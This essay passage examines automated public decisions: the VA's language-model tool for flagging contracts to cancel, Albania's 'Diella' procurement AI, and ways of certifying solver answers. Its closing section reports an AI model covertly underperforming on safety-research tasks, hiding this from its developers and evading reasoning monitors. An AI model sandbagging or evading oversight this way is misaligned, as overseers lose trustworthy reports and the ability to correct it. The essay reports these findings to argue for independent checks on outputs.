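The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts. Among its factual errors, it valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of more than $37 billion, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were in public databases, so Lavingia did not need a language model to find them. Even without the databases, counting repeated values would have exposed the fault in minutes, because 1,100 different contracts would not all have the same price. Lavingia told ProPublica that VA staff later corrected the values.

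Other answers broke the prompt's rules. Lavingia had listed audits and compliance reviews as exceptions to keep, but the model marked many such contracts as "soft services". It marked one contract even though it had described the work as essential to accurate medical records and billing. Anyone can identify this kind of mistake, but only by reading both the prompt and the contract.

For one contract, the model found no information and filled in every field as "not found". It then labeled the contract munchable because there was no evidence of direct clinical support. The contract paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. When the FCC's checker ran out of time, the auction applied a default that could waste money but could not break a promise to a broadcaster. Lavingia's prompt had no comparable default for missing information. Its only label besides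 "munchable" and "not munchable" was "N/A", which he reserved for contract modifications, so a contract that the model had no information about could end up on the list for cancellation.

For most contracts, no fact or rule settles whether the label is right. In a third of cases, the model's stated reason for its label was that VA staff could do the work themselves. That depended on local staffing, pay and the hiring freeze then in force, none of which was in the text. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that some of the services on Lavingia's list are cheaper to buy in, and that bringing them in-house could draw people away from patients. The model also marked several contracts for internet connections, on the grounds that they were many layers removed from care. Those labels may be correct under Lavingia's definition, since a hospital's internet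 line is several steps from the bedside, so the fault there lies in the definition.

### The people who checked the list

Lavingia said that he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top. He insisted that no contract ended "without human review" and that he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its output. *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) quotes the department's spokesman as describing several levels of review, involving the staff responsible for each contract, contracting officials and senior leaders.

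How much protection this gave depends on how much time the reviewers had, and the evidence for that comes mostly from the weeks before the tool existed. On 21 February officials were given under 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions (contracts or individual orders under them), clear them with senior managers and report on them, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026). At half an hour each, that would have occupied about 48 people for the whole period without a break. Some offices did not finish, and the head of one later said that DOGE and senior VA advisers had ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. One internal email limited the justification for keeping a contract to 255 characters.

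In the same round DOGE staff picked out more than 870 contracts. The Spokesman-Review reports that VA employees often objected that the contracts paid for vital operations, and that VA leaders cut them anyway. The power to overrule a model that is wrong can therefore also be used to overrule a reviewer who is right. The VA's own questionnaire for reviewers asked much the same things as Lavingia's prompt: whether a contract provided direct care, needed skills the VA could not hire, or was only administrative support. Unlike the model, the reviewers knew what their hospitals did, but they did not have time to use the questionnaire properly.

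Many VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decision on a contract. As in Gothenburg, a log would have helped, here by recording how often reviewers changed the tool's label.

### What the VA cancelled

By June 2025 ProPublica had found at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list that the VA had cancelled. They included maintenance of a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, analysis of blood samples for a research project, and tools to measure and improve nursing care. Being on the list doesn't prove that the list was the reason for a cancellation. The VA's largest announced round of cancellations cannot have come from the tool, because the department announced it in *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025) on 5 March, 13 days before Lavingia finished his first version.

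Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations. Their letter, from the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, cited the AI tool among their concerns. The inspector general reported in September 2026 that, of 2,210 contract actions reviewed, the VA had terminated 435, worth about $1.1 billion, and had reinstated or never terminated the other 1,775 (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*).

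These totals cover terminations from every source, so they cannot show how many the tool caused, but they do suggest an upper limit. The Senate committee, which counted differently, found at least 650 terminations between 20 January and 30 May 2025, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. Even if all 650 had been on the tool's list, the VA would have kept about two-thirds of the contracts the tool marked. Reviewers may have rejected most of the tool's suggestions, or never reached them. Comparing the tool's list with a list of terminated contracts would show how many marked contracts were terminated, but nobody has published that comparison.

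The inspector general's findings do not link the VA's worst reporting errors to a language model. In May 2025 the department told Congress that a single contract action was worth more than $21 billion, when it was worth $74 million. The inspector general blamed a tracking dashboard that miscalculated values and officials who did not know contracting terms. In July the VA listed 1,667 contracts as terminated or being terminated, but the real number was 366. Most of the others had ended normally, including orders for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the department first valued its terminations at $120.9 billion, about 110 times the final figure. The department already had a habit of not checking its totals, so it would be unfair to blame the AI tool for that habit.

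*VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reports the inspector general's finding that contracting officers generally followed the rules for ending contracts. But those rules govern how an agency ends a contract, so an officer can follow them and still cancel one that a hospital needs.

### What a contractor could check

A contractor whose work the tool had marked could see more of the system than a Gothenburg parent could. Lavingia published a version of the code in late March 2025, and ProPublica later published its analysis of the prompts. A company could run the program on the start of its own contract, but the result would be only suggestive, since a different model, or the same one on another day, might give a different answer.

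The law gave contractors little to check the result against. The VA ended these contracts "for convenience", meaning that the government considered this to be in its own interest, not that the supplier had failed. *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations*, a report by GAO, which audits for Congress, explains that the supplier gets written notice of the date and extent of the termination and generally has a year to propose a settlement. At the VA, 150 of the 267 settlements cost the government nothing and the other 117 cost about $10.6 million in total. A company could therefore negotiate over its costs, but a false "munchable" label was not in itself grounds for appeal. The principles that Italy's Council of State set out in 2019 would have required more, because they oblige an authority to explain the logic of an automated decision.

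Publishing the prompt also made the tool easier to game. Contractors wrote to Lavingia to learn how to avoid cuts. A supplier could improve its chances without changing the service by mentioning direct patient care repeatedly in the first 2,500 words of its next contract, so the tool was far from strategy-proof. Keeping the prompt secret would give little protection, since suppliers would guess the criteria, and honest ones would lose the chance to correct mistakes. It is safer to ask questions whose answers a supplier can't change by rewording the contract.

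### Testing a judgement that has no answer key

A public body can still measure a tool like this one. It could draw 200 contracts at random and have two experienced contracting officers label each one independently, without seeing the tool's answer. Suppose each officer would cancel 40 contracts, and they agree on 170 of the 200, or 85 per cent. Of the 40 contracts each officer would cancel, the other would cancel only 25. Even a tool that marked nothing would agree with each officer on 80 per cent of the contracts.

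A useful test therefore measures how often officers confirm the contracts that the tool marks, and how many of their own choices it misses. If they confirm the tool's marks about as often as a second officer's, it is doing as well as a colleague would. If two experts share only 25 choices out of 40, the authority should rewrite the criterion before it tries to improve the model, because no model can be right about a question that the experts read differently. At half an hour per contract, testing 200 would take two people about three weeks each, including discussion, which is a small effort compared with $1.1 billion of cancellations.

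A tool could also do only the easier part of the job, such as finding the clause that states what a contract buys, quoting it with the page number, and flagging contracts that seem to buy the same thing. An official can check a quotation in seconds, but checking the claim that VA staff could easily do the work means finding out who is free to do it. Officials are more tempted to skip that step when the claim comes with a confidently written reason. Blumenthal, the senator who asked for the investigation, said AI "has to be used thoughtfully" but did not object to it as such.

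### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports his claim that it would oversee all public procurement, be immune to bribes and intimidation, and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Diella had started as a digital assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services.

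There is a serious argument for using language models to score bids, since a program applies the same instructions to every bidder and has no personal stake in the result, while an official might take money or favour friends. But corruption often enters before anyone scores a bid. Suppose a town wants a road repaired, and an official deliberately writes the specification to require five similar jobs completed in the same district, because only his cousin's firm has done that many. A model that applied the specification correctly would reject every other firm, and the contract would look cleaner than before because a machine had awarded it.

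Critics made a broader version of this point. In September 2025 a commentary on European Western Balkans (2025), a regional news site, argued that AI oversight of tenders might offer hope in a thriving democracy, but that in Albania the ruling party had captured nearly all state institutions. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, went further and called Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle funds. The state's National Agency for Information Society built Diella. 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, describes the agency as under investigation over rigged tenders. An investigation is not a finding of guilt, and this one concerns the agency's dealings rather than Diella's answers. But whoever controls the system's instructions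 controls its results, so the builder's honesty matters as much as how the software works.

### What Diella decides

Official statements suggest that Diella had not decided any tenders more than a year after its appointment. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, still described AI in public purchasing as a goal at a ceremony to sign an agreement with UNOPS, the United Nations' procurement body. The government's account, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives autumn of the following year as the target. But *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, an October 2026 report by the Albanian broadcaster Abc News, reports that she promised a start within the autumn.

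In November 2026 the government was promoting a new system built around a central purchasing body that buys for the ministries. Rama said that everything now passes through Diella, according to the headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026). 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reported that a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", would soon join it. The government's own summary of the new model, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, describes a more modest role for technology, which supports every step while people keep making the decisions.

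Both descriptions can be true if officials use Diella to prepare and process tenders. If an official makes the decision, a bidder can ask that official for reasons. If the official signs whatever the system recommends, Albania would have the arrangement that Gothenburg's auditors criticised, in which the system decides in practice while a person is responsible on paper. Calling the software a minister makes it harder to tell which of these is happening.

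The main legal challenge concerns the use of an actor's likeness, not the handling of tenders. Anila Bisha lent her face and voice to the original e-Albania assistant. *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for 'AI minister'* (bne IntelliNews, February 2026) reported that she had taken the government to court. According to Tirana Times, she sued the Council of Ministers, Rama, the information society agency and a state-owned company in Tirana's Administrative Court, and asked the judges to suspend the virtual minister until a final ruling. She says her contract covered only the e-Albania assistant. If she wins, the government may have to change Diella's appearance, but the court can decide the case without examining how the software handles bids.

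### One point on a quality score

Once Diella or a similar system helps to score bids, disputes will probably be about the quality scores. Suppose a city awards up to 60 points for price, calculated as 60 × (lowest price ÷ bidder's price), and up to 40 for quality. Firm A bids €1 million and gets 60 points for price, while Firm B bids €1.1 million and gets 54.5. If a model gives A 30 points for quality and B 36, B wins by 90.5 to 90.

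Bidder A can recalculate the price scores but not the quality scores, and it would have won if the model had given B 35 points for quality instead of 36. As in essay marking, a one-point difference means very little. American electricity operators face a similar problem when two schedules cost almost the same but pay different plants. However, they can calculate an optimality gap, which shows how close their schedule is to the best one, while no solver can provide such a gap for a quality score.

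The city can reduce the problem by turning quality into questions with checkable answers, such as whether the firm guarantees a repair within four hours, and a language model could help to write them. The city can also have the model score each bid several times, before anyone knows the results, and publish in advance what happens when the gap between two bids is smaller than the usual variation between runs. Either a lottery or a second panel would be defensible. Where quality remains a matter of judgement, A needs to see the criteria, the text the model received, every score it gave and the name of the official who accepted the scores. A also needs at least a summary of B's bid, though B will want to keep its bid confidential. Without these, A can't find out whether it deserved to lose by half a point.

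## Checking an answer without trusting the system that produced it

When an authority can write its rules as constraints and a total to minimise or maximise, it can use a solver that nobody fully understands and still check the result with a short program. The solver has to output evidence with its answer, and stronger claims about the answer need evidence that is harder to produce. Quality scores can't be checked this way because the rules do not define a correct score, so a firm that loses a contract by one quality point cannot prove the score wrong.

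### Checking a plan and its cost

As with the FCC's channel plans, checking that an answer is feasible requires no evidence beyond the answer itself. A program substitutes the proposed channels, school places or megawatts into each constraint and checks whether it holds. The check is the same whether a solver, a clerk or a language model produced the answer.

Showing that no better plan exists takes a dual bound, a limit that no feasible plan can beat. Suppose a town needs 100 MWh of electricity for one hour. Plant A can supply up to 60 MWh at €20 each, and plant B up to 80 MWh at €50. A solver proposes 60 from A and 40 from B, for €3,200. The problem is to minimise 20a + 50b subject to

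a + b ≥ 100, a ≤ 60, b ≤ 80.

Multiply the first constraint by 50 and the second by 30:

50a + 50b ≥ 5,000 and 30a ≤ 1,800.

Subtracting gives 20a + 50b ≥ 3,200. The left side is the cost of any plan, so no plan costs less than €3,200 and the solver's plan is the best. The certificate is the pair of numbers 50 and 30, which anyone can check without knowing how the solver found them.

The 50 is the market price, and the 30 is A's profit per MWh at that price. Any other price *p* also gives a valid bound, once the checker subtracts the most that the plants could earn at that price:

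100p − 60·max(0, p − 20) − 80·max(0, p − 50).

At a price of €45 the bound is €3,000, and at €60 it is €2,800. A badly chosen price weakens the bound but cannot make it false. With the €45 bound, the town would know only that its plan costs at most €200 too much. A solver that produces a weak bound can therefore only make its plan look worse than it is.

### Whole numbers and impossible problems

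When a plant must be either on or off, or a station either on or off the air, one set of multipliers is usually not enough, so certificates also use rounding. Suppose three stations all interfere with one another and one channel is left. Let xᵢ be 1 if station i stays on the air and 0 if it does not. The constraints are x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1. Adding them and halving the result gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.5. The sum must be a whole number, so the bound rounds down to 1. This proves that no answer exists if the rules require two of the stations to stay on the air.

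Certificates can also split a problem into cases. A bound that holds both when a plant is on and when it is off holds for the whole problem. A proof log records these steps in order. It can run to gigabytes, but the program that replays it needs to implement only a few rules.

Many "no" answers in the spectrum auction probably had short proofs. *A Computational Study of Feasible Repackings in the FCC Incentive Auctions* (2014) found that, ignoring limits on which channels each station could use, the most common reason for failure was a "blocking clique". This is a group of stations that all conflict with one another and outnumber the channels by one. With 29 channels, a list of 30 such stations proves that the answer is "no", and an owner could have checked it against the FCC's public file. But publishing the list during the auction would have revealed which stations had already left.

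### What proofs cost

Proof logs are now routine in SAT solver research. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) includes instructions for building a solver whose "no" answers are trusted only after two programs accept the proof. VeriPB expands the log into elementary steps, and CakePB, a checker that has itself been proved correct, replays them. *PBLean* (2026) turns such logs into theorems in Lean, a general-purpose proof checker, but takes about 200 seconds on a problem that CakePB checks in under one second.

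In optimization, a proof that an answer is correct takes little time to write but much longer to check. Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, used Gurobi for most of the search and a slower solver that writes proofs to confirm the final answer. Writing the proof added a median of 10.7 per cent to the running time, but checking it took 5.9 times as long as solving. With a limit of one hour per problem, this method solved 741 of 1,786 test problems, compared with 951 when Gurobi did the optimization without proofs.

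The proofs exposed errors that nobody would otherwise have noticed. Gurobi wrongly reported an optimum nine times across four problems. The researchers also found four wrong results from an "exact" version of SCIP, an open-source solver. This version avoids rounding errors by calculating with fractions, but that does not protect it from programming mistakes.

Other reported times for writing and checking proofs vary widely. *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) reports that writing proofs added 14 to 29 per cent to the running time on average for problems with several goals. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that checking a proof took a median of 43 times as long as solving the problem, which the developers consider too slow for practical use.

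SCIP's exact mode became part of its main release in November 2025. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 cases to optimality, while the ordinary mode solved 342 and was about ten times as fast. The exact mode can write a certificate, but the certificate does not cover presolving, the simplification SCIP does before searching. A separate method can certify presolving, but only for problems with yes-or-no variables and whole-number data.

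Splitting a problem makes certificates more manageable. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) divided a mathematical problem into 38 parts, and SCIP's certificates for them totalled 14 gigabytes, whereas the certificate for an undivided run would have exceeded a terabyte. The smaller certificates took 33 minutes of processor time to check. They do not prove that the 38 parts cover the whole problem.

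No public auction or matching system appears to publish proof logs yet. If producing them made the solver ten times slower, an electricity operator could not wait for them before announcing prices. It could still publish its schedule on time and certify overnight that the optimality gap was as small as the solver reported. If the check failed, it could correct prices under its existing rules.

### Auction and matching code with a proof

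For a simple mechanism, programmers can instead prove once that the code is right for every possible input. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (2013) did this with Isabelle, another proof checker. According to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016), work of this kind proved that such an auction allocates only the goods available, never sets a negative price, and produces exactly one result for each set of bids. Isabelle then generated the program from the verified definitions. These guarantees are modest, because an auction could satisfy all three and still give every item to the wrong bidder.

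Stock exchanges have a stronger version. Garg and Sarswat (2022), in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges*, studied markets that match each order as it arrives. They proved that three rules completely determine the trades:

- No buyer and seller who could trade are left waiting.
- Orders with better prices go first, and among equal prices the earlier order goes first.
- The exchange does not lose, invent or alter orders.

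If an exchange's trades differ from those of the verified program, the exchange has broken a rule or kept faulty records. Researchers ran the program on one exchange's records for two stocks. The program's trades matched the exchange's for the first stock but not for the second, because the log listed a cancellation before the order it cancelled.

In *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions*, Garg and Sarswat (2024) present a program that checks ten million orders in under two minutes, where the original would have needed days. While writing it, they found that a standard component of Coq, the proof checker they used, lacked important guarantees, which they had to prove themselves.

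*Double Auctions* (Garg, Raja and colleagues, 2024) covers call auctions, which collect orders and match them all at once. One of its theorems works like a dual bound. For any price *p*, no matching can trade more than the quantity bid at *p* or above plus the quantity offered at *p* or below. Suppose buyers want 60 shares at up to €12 and 50 at up to €9, while sellers offer 40 at €8 or more and 70 at €11 or more. With *p* = 10, the limit is 60 + 40 = 100 shares. An exchange can reach this limit by trading 60 shares at €11 and 40 at €8. At a single price it can trade at most 60, so the rules must state whether all trades have to be at the same price.

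When the researchers ran their verified program on 100 stocks from a real exchange, it flagged three. For each of the three, the exchange had left an order to sell at any price unmatched. Each order book also held an update with exactly the same price and time as the auction, which the researchers suspect the exchange's own system entered. They say the exchange may have been applying an unusual rule they did not know about. In that case, the check still found a difference between the rules outsiders knew and the rules the exchange applied.

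For matching, *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching* (2026) proves in Lean that a procedure for deciding which options to show participants, and when, reaches the same result as deferred acceptance. But Lean checks only the mathematical description of the procedure. The calculations run in separate Python programs, so the proof does not rule out errors in the Python code.

AI-written mathematics also pairs an untrusted search with a trusted check. The researcher Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that in November 2026 OpenAI's AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the shapes that linear constraints describe, and that the disproof passed the proof checker Lean. Mathematicians do not have to trust the AI, but someone still has to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the conjecture and not something easier.

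### Learned shortcuts for power grids

Grid operators also face harder problems than the town with two plants. One is alternating-current optimal power flow (AC-OPF), which seeks the cheapest combination of outputs from the running plants that respects the physics of voltage and the limits on every line. The equations are nonlinear, and planners may need answers for thousands of scenarios, so researchers train neural networks to predict the answer directly. These networks replace the solver, whereas the learned settings in SATFC speed it up.

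In *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026) tested GridSFM, a model Microsoft trained on dozens of grids, on 500 scenarios for each of two artificial grids modelled on Texas and South Carolina. After extra training on 100 solved Texas scenarios, GridSFM's typical prediction came within 0.44 per cent of the solver's cost. But 24.1 per cent of its predictions overloaded a line, and the power flowing in and out typically differed by 89 MW at the worst point on the grid. Every South Carolina prediction overloaded at least one line.

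An ordinary solver can still use the predictions as a starting point. On the South Carolina grid, predictions from a model trained on 1,000 scenarios made the solver 1.55 times as fast. Starting from a simple linear approximation, which needs no training, made it 1.48 times as fast.

A bad prediction can look excellent if it is judged only by cost. In *ML-OPF-Bench* (2026), a simple linear regression had a cost gap of −0.003 per cent on a 300-point grid with a linear version of the problem, but it broke the constraints more than most methods did. A negative gap is a warning, because a plan can cost less than the best feasible one only by breaking a constraint.

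Repairing a prediction helps but does not always work. In the same benchmark, a solver-based repair failed on 108 of 1,000 AC-OPF cases for the 300-point grid. *UNION* (2026) adjusts the plants' settings until every limit holds, but fails if no adjustment helps or it runs out of steps. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports networks that ran 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as a solver but left small imbalances between supply and demand. A slower type of network met all demand by passing its predictions through an ordinary power-flow calculation, and ran 40 to 140 times as fast as the solver.

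*Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) tested four models and found that none of their predictions met its accuracy standard. The standard allows a power error of only 0.0001 MW, so missing it is much less alarming than an 89 MW imbalance.

A simplified, linear version of the problem allows a firmer guarantee. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) uses one network to predict the plants' output and another to predict prices. A fixed formula then corrects the output to match demand. If the predicted outputs total 90 MW, demand is 100 MW and total capacity is 150 MW, the formula moves every plant a sixth of the way towards its maximum, which brings the total to 100 MW. The predicted prices give a valid bound on the optimal cost,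 much as any price did for the town. Each answer therefore comes with a proven optimality gap, and an ordinary solver takes over when the gap exceeds the user's limit.

On 240,000 cases for the largest test grid, the method was 925 times as fast as a solver on 24 processors when the limit was 1 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, the same networks were only 64 times as fast. Both limits are looser than the 0.1 per cent used in the tests on PJM-sized markets, where the choice among near-optimal schedules shifted payments between plants. The method also does not decide which plants to switch on, and it heavily penalizes overloaded lines instead of forbidding them, so it can accept a small overload. It suits planners who study thousands of possible days better than an operator who has to set payments.

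### A correct answer to the wrong problem

A certificate shows only that an answer is correct for the problem as coded. Even if Gothenburg's software had produced a valid proof for every placement, the city would still have sent children to schools across the river, because the code measured straight-line distance.

Language models now write such code from plain-language descriptions, and their mistakes can be hard to see. Suppose a town wants two firms to run its bus routes, at least one of them local. Two local firms bid €40,000 and €45,000, and an outside firm bids €60,000. The cheapest valid choice is both local firms, for €85,000. If the language model writes "exactly one" instead of "at least one", the solver picks the cheaper local firm and the outside firm for €100,000, and produces a valid proof that no cheaper choice satisfies the constraints as written.

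*NLData2Opt* (2026) found that the models' programs ran more often than they gave the right total. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) lists best benchmark scores of 97.3 per cent on simple linear problems, 57 per cent on problems from industry, and 31.1 per cent on retail problems with many interacting constraints. Later models probably do better, but a score of 97.3 per cent still means about one wrong answer in 37.

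The scores are also uncertain because the benchmarks contain mistakes. For *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025), 11 experts checked the problems by hand and found faulty descriptions, unsolvable problems and wrong answer keys. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* puts the error rate between 15 and 54 per cent. Its retail benchmark is more reliable because people verified the answers.

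Comparing only the final totals can miss an error. If the outside firm had bid €42,000, the constraints "exactly one" and "at least one" would have given the same result, and the mistake would have gone unnoticed until the next tender. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) therefore scores the variables, constraints and goal separately, although it covers only four problems.

Certificates can do part of this work. *RPX* (2026) checks a proof of how one mathematical model relates to another. Officials could approve a plain, slow model they understand, let an AI rewrite it for speed, and require a proof that the new version still gives the right answer. *RPX* does not cover the translation from prose to the first model. To check that, an authority needs small cases with answers worked out by hand, such as Stockholm's example of Lucas and Alice, and preferably a second model that other people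 write from the original prose. India's two teams instead worked from one shared specification.

### Valid answers that could be much better

A system can satisfy every constraint and still do poor work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 per cent of graded items when coding tasks were presented as safety research and about 16 per cent when matched tasks were presented as AI capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

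Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal a bad answer. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI found that models of this class could evade monitoring of their reasoning when testers told them to. A public body is therefore safer measuring the answers themselves. If an optimizer returned a power schedule that was valid but 5 per cent too expensive, a feasibility check would pass it, but a good dual bound would show the gap.

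For some problems, no available bound is tight enough to show how good an answer is. Nobody could compute the best set of stations for the whole United States, so a poor set could have gone unnoticed. A second solver can then provide a comparison. If it finds a plan 3 per cent cheaper from the same data, the first solver fell short by at least that much. If it finds nothing better, both solvers may still be weak, so the second should use a different method to reduce the chance that they miss the same better plan.

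A benchmark of problems with known best answers shows how far a system usually falls short of them. The authority can build one from regions small enough to solve exactly, as Newman and colleagues did around New York. Because Astra's effort depended on how the work was presented, the test problems should look like real ones and be mixed in with them. An authority that replaces a solver can also keep running the old one on each day's data, as a regular comparison and a fallback if the new system fails.
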